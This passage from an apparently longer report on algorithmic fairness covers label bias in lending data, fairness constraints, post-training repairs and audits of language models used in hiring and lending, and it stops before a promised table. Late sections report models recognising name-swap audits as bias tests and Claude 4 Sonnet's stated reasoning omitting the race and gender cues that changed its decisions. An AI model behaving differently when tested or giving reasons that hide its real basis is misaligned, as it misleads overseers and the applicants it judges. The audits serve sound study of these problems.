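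Equalized odds fails in the same example because it also compares people with negative labels. In group A, the best model approves 225 of the 400 people with a negative label, or 56%. In group B, it approves 400 of 600, or 67%, because 175 of those 400 are creditworthy people whom the officers refused. The constraint rules out this model because the two rates differ. Of the models that satisfy the constraint, the one most accurate on the labels matches the rates by making worse decisions in group A, where it refuses about 31 strong applicants and approves 73 weak ones. If a third of B's creditworthy members were missing from the records instead of mislabelled, the best model's rates would match across the groups and equalized odds would work.

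With demographic parity, the pattern is reversed. If a third of B's creditworthy members were missing, only 72% of its remaining applicants would be strong, compared with 75% in A. To equalise approval rates, the model would have to refuse about 31 strong applicants in A or approve 25 weak ones in B. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *How to be fair?*, that even if two groups truly qualify at the same rate, selective loss of records can leave the correct model with a gap in approval rates on the biased data. A developer who removes that gap moves away from the correct model.

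Demographic parity works in the lending example because mislabelling doesn't change how many applicants are strong, although Blum and Stangl also describe it as inadequate for label bias. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best model. When label bias is the only fault, these conditions are the same as those for equal opportunity.

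The constraint can also succeed where reweighing fails. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people in group B are qualified and the inputs identify them perfectly. If two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data and half of the qualified people are wrongly labelled negative, 125 of the remaining 500 people have a positive label. This 25% matches the true rate, so a developer who compared it with a rate of 25% in group A would find nothing to correct. But with slightly more bias, most of the qualified people would have a negative label, and an ordinary model would reject them all.

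### When the conditions fail

Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If the officers had refused more than 57% of the creditworthy people in group B, the first condition would fail, and the constrained model would satisfy equal opportunity by refusing everyone in both groups.

Mild bias can have this effect if it accumulates over several steps. Suppose applications pass through several reviews, and each review wrongly rejects a random third of the remaining creditworthy applicants in B. The constraint still works after two reviews, when 56% of all creditworthy applicants in B have a negative label, but it fails after three, when 70% do. Sharma and Deshpande give limits on how many such steps there can be before a constraint fails. They also relax some of the original assumptions. For example, the chance of an unexpected outcome can vary from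 person to person as long as it stays below a limit. The proof also extends to data of any shape if the model may decline to decide borderline cases and the best such model satisfies equal opportunity.

The assumption that label errors are random matters more in practice. If all 200 of the officers' wrongful refusals had been of strong applicants, the best model would approve 87.5% of the people with a positive label in A but only 81% in B. To meet the constraint, the trained model would have to refuse about 54 strong applicants in A. It would still be far better than a model that refuses everyone in B, but it would no longer be the best model.

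*Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports a test of FairBatch, which adjusts how often each group appears during training to reduce a gap between groups. The test used photographs of faces with deliberately biased labels. FairBatch was less accurate than ordinary training at both the lower level of bias (80.3% compared with 84.8%) and the higher level (72.1% compared with 77.0%), and the gaps between groups were no smaller at either level.

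A developer can sometimes tell from the data that the assumptions are wrong. Favier and colleagues give an invented example with 63 men, of whom 71% have a positive label, and 37 women, of whom 27% do. Suppose a developer assumes that men and women qualify equally often, and that the difference comes entirely from label errors that depend only on sex and the true outcome. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does, so there can't be any errors among the men, and their true rate is 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have a positive label, so at least two thirds of all qualified women must have one. Since only 27% of the women have a positive label, at most 41% can be qualified, so the two assumptions can't both be true.

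The same data fit another explanation, that men and women with the same degree qualify equally often and a third of the qualified women were mislabelled. If that is right, a constraint that equalised overall approval rates would overcorrect. The check can only rule explanations out, because several patterns of bias usually fit the same records.

### Simulations with different kinds of bias

Baumann's thesis includes simulations, first published with four colleagues in 2023, that introduce one fault at a time. Each uses 100,000 artificial people in two groups and tests the model against the true outcome. Historical bias means that the groups really differ because of past injustice. Measurement bias means that they are alike but the data wrongly show a difference. The researchers tried leaving out the protected attribute and, separately, enforcing various fairness measures after training:

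| Simulated fault | Leaving out the protected attribute | Enforcing equal approval rates | Enforcing equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias in an input | No effect | Closes that gap but lowers accuracy | Closes that gap, with little effect on accuracy |
| Measurement bias in an input | Creates gaps and lowers accuracy | Not needed | Not needed |
| Historical bias in the outcome | Equalises approval rates | Closes that gap but lowers accuracy | Closes that gap, with little effect on accuracy |
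| Measurement bias in the label | Removes the gaps | Removes the gaps if the bias is uniform | Fails |

In the second row, a model that knows each person's group can learn to correct the faulty input, so no repair is needed. In the last row, leaving out the attribute and enforcing equal approval rates were the only methods that worked, because neither uses the biased labels to measure fairness.

Equal true positive rates failed here despite the proof for equal opportunity, probably because the label errors weren't random. The simulation lowered every group member's underlying score by the same amount, so people just above the cutoff lost their positive labels and the strongest candidates kept theirs. The measured true positive rate was therefore based on the candidates who were easiest to recognise.

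Both successful repairs depended on how the researchers had built the simulation. Leaving out the attribute worked because the other inputs contained no information about group, so the model had no gap to inherit. A lender that uses postcode and school has inputs that do contain such information. Enforcing equal approval rates worked because the bias was the same for everyone. In a further test, the labels were biased against women with low salaries and in favour of women with high ones. Equalising approval rates then did little to improve the other measures of fairness, while leaving out the attribute still worked.

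Choosing a repair requires a judgement about the source of the bias that can't be made from the data alone. Adriaensen and colleagues note that historical and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent in this model and differ only in their source. A lender could see the same records in the cases described in the third and fourth rows of the table, but equalising true positive rates would be reasonable in one case and useless in the other.

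### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Developers often describe fairness as something they pay for with accuracy. In the lending example, this is true on the officers' labels and false on actual repayment:

| Training goal | Accuracy on the officers' labels | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest error in the worst-off group | 65% | 55% |
| Equalized odds | 60.4% | 67.9% |
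| Demographic parity | 62.5% | 70% |
| Equal opportunity | 62.5% | 70% |

Each constraint improves the model's actual accuracy by about 13 to 15 percentage points, but makes the model seem 2.5 to 4.6 points less accurate when it is judged on past decisions. A lender that chose a model by its accuracy on those decisions would therefore choose one of the two worst.

Wick and colleagues (2019), as described by Favier and colleagues, found the same effect in simulated data. They built a data set in which the groups qualified equally often, added label bias and selection bias, and trained models on the biased data. Models trained with a fairness intervention were more accurate on the original, unbiased data than models trained without one.

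These results depend on the groups having equal true rates, as they do in the simulations and the lending example. If the true rates differ, equal approval rates lead to the wrong decisions described in the section on reweighting, so the lender would need audited cases to find out whether an apparent loss of accuracy is real.

### When constraints harm the people they are meant to protect

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and others have argued that fairness constraints can leave everyone worse off, including the groups they are supposed to help. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and colleagues make this case with the earlier diabetes example, in which screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. To miss the same share of diabetes cases among Asian and White patients, a clinic could screen Asian patients above a risk of 2.5% and White patients above 0.9%. It would then miss 0.7% of cases in both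 groups, but some patients in each group would be worse off. Equal screening rates would also leave some patients in each group worse off.

The underlying difficulty is called "infra-marginality". A group's error rates depend both on how the model treats people near the decision threshold and on how many people in the group are far from it. Two groups can therefore have different error rates even if the model applies the same standard to everyone.

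The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose the officers judged everyone correctly, but only 500 of group B's applications are strong. As before, 70% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones repay. A model that approves every strong applicant accepts 87.5% of the creditworthy people in A and 70% of those in B. The least costly way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse 150 strong applicants in A, 105 of whom would have repaid, and approve no one else in B.

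Leaving out the protected attribute worked well in Baumann's simulation of biased labels but does harm in the diabetes data. A model without race or ethnicity would recommend against screening nearly 14% of Asian patients even though they could expect to benefit. It would recommend screening about 9% of White patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

The best reply to this argument is that it assumes the risk estimates are accurate. That assumption is reasonable for diabetes, where the survey behind the estimates includes laboratory results, but not for a lender whose labels are its officers' decisions. If that lender approved everyone with a score above 50%, it would refuse everyone in group B, even though it would seem to apply one standard to all applicants. Blum and Stangl's constraint leads to the model that Corbett-Davies and Goel would want, which approves applicants from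 either group whose true chance of repaying is above 50%. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the available scores measure that chance.

Some trade-offs remain even with accurate predictions, because a budget can't cover everyone. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and risk arrest. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. A policy that maximised attendance would get 730 more people to court and give about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides would reduce the number to 710. They consider neither policy the correct one, since the choice depends on how much a fairer distribution of rides is worth compared with 20 more people attending court.

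## Changing a model that has already been trained

Fully retraining a model may be slow, expensive or impossible, for example because a vendor supplied it or the original records are gone. A developer can still change the thresholds that turn scores into decisions, retrain a small part of the model, or try to remove the influence of particular training examples. Each of these repairs relies on some set of labels to decide what to change, so a developer who has only the old labels can repeat the old bias.

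### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues proposed keeping the model's scores unchanged and giving each group its own threshold. For equal opportunity, the developer finds the threshold in each group that produces each possible true positive rate, then picks the rate with the lowest total loss from mistakes.

Suppose the lender's finished model uses each applicant's group and the grade of the application, strong or weak, and learned from the officers' decisions. The lender now approves everyone who scores above 50%:

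| Applicants | Number | Score | True repayment rate | Decision with one threshold | Decision with a threshold of 40% for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 750 | 70% | 70% | Approve | Approve |
| A, weak | 250 | 30% | 30% | Refuse | Refuse |
| B, strong | 750 | 46.7% | 70% | Refuse | Approve |
| B, weak | 250 | 20% | 30% | Refuse | Refuse |

The lender can give both groups the same true positive rate, measured on the officers' labels, by refusing everyone (0%), approving the strong applicants (87.5%) or approving everyone (100%). Approving the strong applicants produces the fewest disagreements with the officers, 750 compared with 1,000 for each of the other policies, so the lender chooses that policy and lowers B's threshold to 40%. This produces the same decisions as training under an equal-opportunity constraint. Both methods work because the officers' errors were random among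 creditworthy people in B.

Equalized odds is harder to reach because a single threshold per group has to match two rates at once. The usual solution is to set two thresholds for each group, approve everyone above the upper one, and approve people between them with a fixed probability. The lender then can't classify any group more accurately than the group for which the scores work worst.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit fairness constraints would cost a lender. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months, and assumed that the lender makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Using one score threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian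 ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

A developer can choose the thresholds using only a table of scores and outcomes for each group, without access to the model's inputs or training data.

### How thresholds compare with other methods

Because thresholds are simple, many researchers assumed that changing the data or the training would work better. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this by training 11,000 models on six data sets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. They compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including the reductions method, and tried 50 settings of each. Most of the tasks used US census survey data to predict outcomes such as income, employment or commuting time, with race as the protected attribute.

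Earlier comparisons often put the threshold method at a disadvantage. A constrained model may look better only because its underlying scores are more accurate, or because it leaves some gap between groups while the thresholds close it completely. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first problem by "unprocessing" each model, which means choosing the thresholds that maximize its accuracy regardless of fairness. They dealt with the second by writing a version of the threshold method that allows a gap of any chosen size.

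They then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its thresholds. At every size of gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. The reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. On three of the five census tasks, though, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method.

Cruz and Hardt measured both accuracy and fairness on recorded labels, and left out COMPAS partly because of measurement bias. Using recorded labels is reasonable for a survey that asks people whether they have a job, but it would not be for the lender. On the officers' labels, a model that approved exactly the people who would repay would seem both less accurate and less fair than one that copied the officers, with a gap of 33 percentage points in false positive rates. The study is good evidence that thresholds are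 an efficient way to equalise error rates when the labels are right. It did not test methods that correct labels, and it used only tables, not images or text.

### The order within each group

A threshold decides how far down a group's ranking the approvals go, but it can't change the ranking. In the savings club example, the model that learned from the officers' decisions wrongly ranked club members below everyone else, so the lender could equalise the groups' approval rates exactly and still choose the wrong people in group B. If the lender sets aside 250 loans for group B, non-members will get them first, and 125 borrowers will repay. If the loans went to members instead, 175 would repay.

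### Retraining the last layer

Changing the ranking requires changing the model, but not necessarily all of it. In a neural network that classifies images, the early layers turn each picture into a list of features, and the last layer weights each feature and adds up the results. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a biased network has often learned the right features, but its last layer gives too much weight to the wrong ones.

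Their main example was Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A network trained on these images was right only 73.8% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, so the network could recognise the birds but had also been using the background. A network trained on balanced data reached 94.7%.

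The repair is to replace the model's last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from every combination of label and group. Kirichenko and colleagues built these sets from validation data. They kept every example from the smallest combination, drew the same number from each of the others, and averaged the results of ten such draws.

| Task and misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
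|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: whether sentences contradict (negation) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The CelebA result is the closest to a discrimination problem. Blond men make up only 1% of the photographs, so the network had learned to treat being male as evidence against blond hair. Once the early layers had processed each image, retraining the layer took minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images. Retraining can fail if the early layers never learned the right features, as happened in an artificial test where a simple shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training and the real signal was much harder to learn.

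Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining the last layer brought significant gains only when the repair set was better balanced than the training set. They varied the balance of each set separately, from one minority example for every 20 majority examples up to equal numbers. A repair set less balanced than the training set made the model worse. Retraining on a repair set with a given balance gave results close to those of training the whole network on data with that balance. Earlier studies had seemed to show that the repair set did not have to be balanced, but their successful methods had balanced it indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples the model got wrong.

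A developer can also add a fairness requirement when retraining the last layer. In one experiment in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), ordinary retraining of that layer left an equalized-odds gap of 41.2 percentage points on test data. Adding the requirement reduced the gap to 6.2 points, while accuracy fell from 87.1% to 84.1%. With the requirement, the gap on the training data was only 2.1 points, so a developer should measure the gap on people whose data was not used in the retraining.

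### Deleting harmful training examples

If the developer still has the training data, they can also find the most harmful examples, remove them and retrain the model with the same training code. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's performance on each validation example. They average these estimates within each group, give more weight to groups with higher error, and delete every training example whose total effect is harmful.

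They tried this on photographs labelled "young" or "old", with 40,000 examples from the common combinations of age and gender and 10,000 from the rare ones. Balancing the groups at random would have meant deleting 30,000 photographs. Deleting about 10,000 chosen ones worked better. The table gives worst-group accuracy on this task and three others:

| Data | Ordinary training | Random balancing | Last layer retrained | Harmful examples deleted |
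|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| CelebA: blond hair | 45.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 67.8% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

Many of the worst examples in the age data had wrong labels. They were concentrated in odd combinations such as "young" people with grey hair. So the method seems to find some label errors as well as imbalance, if the validation labels are right. It needs group labels only for the validation data. A version that guesses the groups reached 76.0% on the age task, but it may not find the groups the law protects.

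Finding the examples takes a lot of compute, because the estimates typically come from 100 models, each trained on half of the data. Influence functions take less compute but may not be good enough. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* reports that several of them were less effective than its own method at exposing the effects of label bias, and still too slow for its purposes.

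Deleting a wrong label also achieves less than correcting it. Suppose the lender identified all 200 people in group B whom the officers had wrongly refused. Deleting their records would leave 400 approvals and 400 refusals, an approval rate of 50%. A model using postcode and school would still have an inherited gap of 5.3 points. Changing their labels to approvals would raise the rate to 60% and remove the gap.

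### Approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to produce the model that would have resulted from training without certain examples, but without doing the training. Researchers developed it for privacy law, which can entitle people to have their data deleted. One method uses the same quantities as influence functions. If the training set has n examples, removing example j changes the model's parameters by roughly

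(1/n) × H⁻¹ ∇L(j)

Another method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples, so that the model gets worse at predicting their labels.

*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) compared five methods, including full retraining as a benchmark, on three sets of images. In one, the model had to recognise smiles in a data set with about 60,000 smiling women and 10,000 smiling men. The best results were improvements in demographic parity of 97% on the smile task, 95% for bird photographs taken at different distances, and 30% for images with an artificial red patch, with little loss of accuracy.

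There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. If the women in the photographs do smile more often, a model can score better on demographic parity by missing some of their smiles. One of the methods also needs a "teacher" model, which the researchers trained from scratch on the remaining data, so it doesn't avoid retraining. And the researchers knew which examples to remove because they had defined or created the bias themselves.

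Removing too much can create the opposite bias. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) removed examples from the Adult census data one at a time and measured how each removal affected demographic parity and test error. The two effects were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.11), so removing an example that harms fairness often makes predictions worse. Most of the examples a typical method removes are borderline, but the method treats them the same as the most harmful ones.

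Their alternative gives each example its own weight, which can reduce its influence slightly or even increase it. The weights make the gap as small as possible without letting the estimated change push it past zero or letting the estimated error on validation data rise. The limit on error is a problem if the validation labels are biased. In the lending example, raising the scores of B's strong applicants from 46.7% to the correct 70% increases the error on the officers' labels, so the limit would rule out that correction.

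### When the repair data have the same bias

The same difficulty affects every method in this section. Suppose the lender refits its savings club model on a new repair set, which for such a simple model is the same as retraining the last layer. The result depends on where the labels come from:

| Repair set | Score for club members | Score for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, officers' labels | 46.7% | 51.1% |
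| Balanced by group and label, officers' labels | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| The same, if all the wrongful refusals were of club members | 39.1% | 53.4% |
| Random sample, audited labels | 70% | 56.7% |

A random sample with the officers' labels restores the original model. Balancing has the same effect as reweighing, which puts members first if the officers' errors were random and last if the officers singled members out. Only the audited labels give the true rates.

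Setting thresholds to correct bias can fail without any warning. As an earlier example showed, biased labels can completely hide a gap in true positive rates, so a developer who used those labels to set thresholds would see no gap to correct.

The standard benchmarks don't show how serious this is, because they mostly test whether a model relies on a misleading feature. Some of their labels are wrong, including some in Waterbirds, but the errors don't resemble those a prejudiced decision-maker would make. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test in which up to 60% of the labels in minority groups are wrong and the other groups' labels are unchanged. It describes this challenge as previously overlooked. High scores on the older benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method can repair label bias.

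### Repair without a theory

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, object to the whole approach, arguing that AI researchers treat models as finished objects to patch instead of studying how training produced the fault. In fairness research, they write, developers measure bias after training and then try one repair after another, because they have no theory to predict which change to the data would produce the model they want. For example, training an image generator on data that matches the real share of women in each profession doesn't make its images match that share, and nobody knows what share in the data would.

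Patches can also leave the fault in place. After Google Photos labelled Black people as apes, Google tried for years to fix the problem and eventually stopped the product from recognising primates.

The argument is strongest for large generative models. For simpler models, some theory of the kind they ask for already exists. The rule for inherited gaps predicts how much of a label gap will reach the scores, and the conditions for equal opportunity specify when a constraint will recover the right model. But developers rarely have the facts about the labels that using either one requires, so they often do have to try a repair and test it.

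The case for changing a trained model is that people are already subject to its decisions, and developing a theory may take years. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary and want research on training to supplement them. A lender that knows its model wrongly refuses people in group B has good reason to change the threshold now, as long as it doesn't treat the smaller gap between groups as proof that the scores are right.

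### Choosing between repair and retraining

Repairing a model is cheaper than retraining it mainly when the model is a large neural network. The lender's model has only a few inputs and would take seconds to retrain. If the lender still has its 2,000 records, it would do better to correct the labels and retrain. In the earlier example, auditing 150 refusals was enough to remove the inherited gap.

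Access often decides the matter:

| Repair | What the developer needs | Group needed for each new decision? | Can it change the order within a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | Scores and outcomes for each group | Yes | No |
| Last-layer retraining | The model's internals and a repair set | No | Yes |
| Deleting examples | Training data, training code and a validation set | No | Yes |
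| Approximate unlearning | The model's internals and, usually, training data | No | Yes |

A hospital or lender that receives only scores from a vendor can adjust only the thresholds. Where the law forbids using a person's group in the decision, thresholds can't be used, but the other three methods can if the developer is allowed to hold data on groups for the repair.

The size of the audit also matters. With only a few hundred people, the lender could set thresholds with some confidence, because a threshold is just one number per group. With 100 creditworthy people from a group, the margin of error on a true positive rate of 80% is about 8 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 4. The lender would have to audit about 170 applicants from each group to find 100 creditworthy people, and about 670 to find 400. A last layer has a weight for every feature, so retraining it on a few hundred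 people would risk fitting it to chance patterns. Kirichenko and colleagues had fewer examples than features in some of their repair sets, so they penalised large weights to make the layer ignore irrelevant features.

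## Removing inherited bias from language models

Some lenders and employers ask an existing large language model, such as GPT or Claude, whether to approve an application instead of training their own model. Most of the repairs described so far are hard to apply in this case. The model reads the application as text, so there is no table of features to prune, and it wasn't trained on a column of past decisions that the lender could correct. It learned mainly by predicting the next word in text that can run to trillions of words, far too much for anyone to relabel.

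Bias can enter at three stages. During pretraining, the model picks up associations from text that people wrote for other purposes. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of example answers, which may be skewed. Finally, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that these raters prefer. Biderman and colleagues note that preference training can reduce bias or add new bias that depends on who the raters are. They also cite evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning.

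### What audits of recent models find

Most audits borrow a method from field experiments on employers, in which researchers send out the same résumé under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 models. Each model received about 24,000 pairs of candidates for real US job postings and decided whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, offered interviews to candidates with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than to those with Black-sounding names. A field experiment at large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no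 clear gap by race or gender.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. They had another language model suggest facts that might sway the decisions, then changed each fact in hundreds or thousands of applications. They looked for changes that altered decisions but that the tested models rarely gave as a reason. Across the three kinds of decision, every such gender bias favoured women and every such race or ethnicity bias favoured the minority group, mostly by 2 to 6 points.

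The direction of the bias can reverse when the auditor asks for a salary instead of a yes-or-no decision. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. All five estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from the researchers' wording, which described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them.

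Neighbourhoods can produce a much larger gap than names. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) showed four small open models 8,373 real US mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model saw every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Three of the four models refused the minority-area version more often. The largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas of New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications with the original figures and 34.0% with those of the mostly White neighbourhood.

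Llama-3.1-8B also had the largest preference for Black-sounding names in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. A developer who had seen only that audit might have tried to make the model less favourable to Black applicants, which would have made its mortgage decisions worse. The mortgage figures may overstate what would happen in practice, because the prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage outright and, without credit scores, gave the models little other information to use.

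The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area of New York, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the White-area versions. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this difference. Applicants can't correct or dispute a reason like "Other".

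Some audits find no significant gap between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first helped a candidate by at least as much as the largest group difference they measured. They used short prompts and only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, so the result may not hold for longer, more realistic prompts.

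They also found a problem with the usual test. When four copies of one profile differed only in name, the models ranked them all equal. When asked later, without any hint, what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also gave equal ranks to profiles that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. But if the models always tie the profiles, researchers can't tell how they would choose between applicants who differ. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applicants of varying quality and assigned names so that no group had stronger applications overall.

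### Filtering text and swapping groups

Filtering removes stereotyped or abusive passages before training, and balancing adds text about groups that appear too rarely. Filtering can make balancing harder, because deleting stereotyped sentences about a group leaves fewer sentences about it.

The usual way to balance text is to copy each passage and swap the group it mentions. If "engineer" appears near "he" 900 times and near "she" 100 times, adding a swapped copy of every sentence brings both to 1,000. Swapping words from a simple list produces mistakes, such as a woman with prostate cancer. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) explains that English job profiles often barely change when the gender is swapped, while French, Spanish and German ones need new word endings and job titles throughout. Its method required people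 to check the results.

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) combined these steps. They used language models to build lists of words for each group, measured how often each group appeared, filtered out explicit stereotypes and added swapped text that took account of grammar and context. This reduced the measured bias in the text, but models of up to 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on the cleaned text did not consistently do better on tests of bias. This is weak evidence about cleaning text before pretraining, because the models had already learned from uncleaned text. Görge and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning on any text can change a model's bias score. A fair test therefore compares a model fine-tuned on the cleaned text with one fine-tuned on the original text, a comparison that some earlier studies left out.

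Swapping can work better for a narrow task. In a text-classification experiment in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), adding a copy of each sentence with the pronouns swapped reduced the accuracy gap between male and female examples to 0.7 points. Overall accuracy fell from 96.7% to 95.6%, which the paper attributes to the many near-duplicates.

In the lending example, swapping would leave the bias carried by postcode and school. Suppose the lender fine-tunes a language model on its 2,000 old applications, each of which states the applicant's group, with the officers' decisions as the answers. It adds a copy of every application with the group changed and the decision unchanged. Each group now has 1,000 approvals among 2,000 applications, so the stated group no longer predicts approval. But the copies keep the original postcode and school,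 which still predict it. The model's scores would have the same 10.6-point gap between groups as if the lender had withheld the group, yet an audit that changed only the stated group would find no difference.

If the lender also swapped postcode and school, the gap would disappear, but everyone would score 50%, which is 10 points too low. The same thing happened when the lender deleted both inputs.

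### Correcting decisions and preferences

Fine-tuning on corrected decisions is the closest equivalent to correcting labels. The lender pairs the text of each old application with an audited decision and trains the model to make that decision more likely. Mistakes left in the labels may do more harm here, because text can reveal a person's group almost perfectly, as the admissions documents did with gender. If the lender corrected only half of the wrongful refusals, a language model that could identify each applicant's group from the text would inherit a gap of nearly 10 points, compared with 5.3 for a model given only postcode and school.

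None of the audits above tested this repair. The mortgage audit did include a version of Llama fine-tuned for finance, which still refused minority-area applications 8.8 points more often than others on average, compared with 12.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B. It was also more likely to cite insufficient cash in minority neighbourhoods. This result is not evidence against the repair, because the model was trained on finance in general, not on corrected lending decisions.

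Preference data need separate attention because training can turn a mild leaning among raters into a strong one. Suppose two answers are identical except that one recommends a man for promotion and the other a woman, and raters prefer the first 60% of the time. In the usual method, a second model learns to give each answer a reward, so that the difference between the two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first:

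ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Training then makes answers with high rewards more likely, while a penalty of strength β holds the model close to its starting point. If training reaches the best balance between the two, the odds of recommending the man are multiplied by

exp(0.41 / β)

A model that started out recommending each half the time would end up recommending the man 69% of the time if β is 0.5, and 98% if β is 0.1. Real training usually stops short of these rates, but it can still push the model above the raters' 60%.

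The developer can repair the data by adding a copy of each comparison with the genders swapped and the winner unchanged. Raters then appear to prefer the man and the woman equally often, so the difference in rewards is zero and training doesn't change the odds. This has the same weakness as swapping groups in text, because a women's college or a maternity gap keeps its effect unless the developer swaps that too. The developer could also hide names from the raters, or have a second set of raters judge a sample to check whether the first set's choices depend on group.

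Overcorrection during preference training may explain why newer models favour women and Black applicants. Gao and colleagues consider their results consistent with that explanation, but they compared different models rather than the same model before and after this training, so the change could also have come from new pretraining text or new example answers. A developer who corrects an old bias needs to test whether the model now has the opposite one, since rejecting applicants for being men is also discrimination.

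### Telling the model not to discriminate

An employer that uses a commercial model through the internet can't retrain the model but can add an instruction to ignore race and sex. Earlier studies had found that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that result and then tested more realistic hiring prompts. They used résumés from information-technology workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and tried four instructions against bias.

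With simple prompts, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below about 2 points in four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, while keeping the same instructions. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 12 points, and the gap reached 15 points with some individual instructions. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black or female candidates. Meta's careers page contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but deleting them made little difference.

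Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

In the mortgage audit, instructions sometimes made the gap larger. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-area version, averaged over the states and groups tested:

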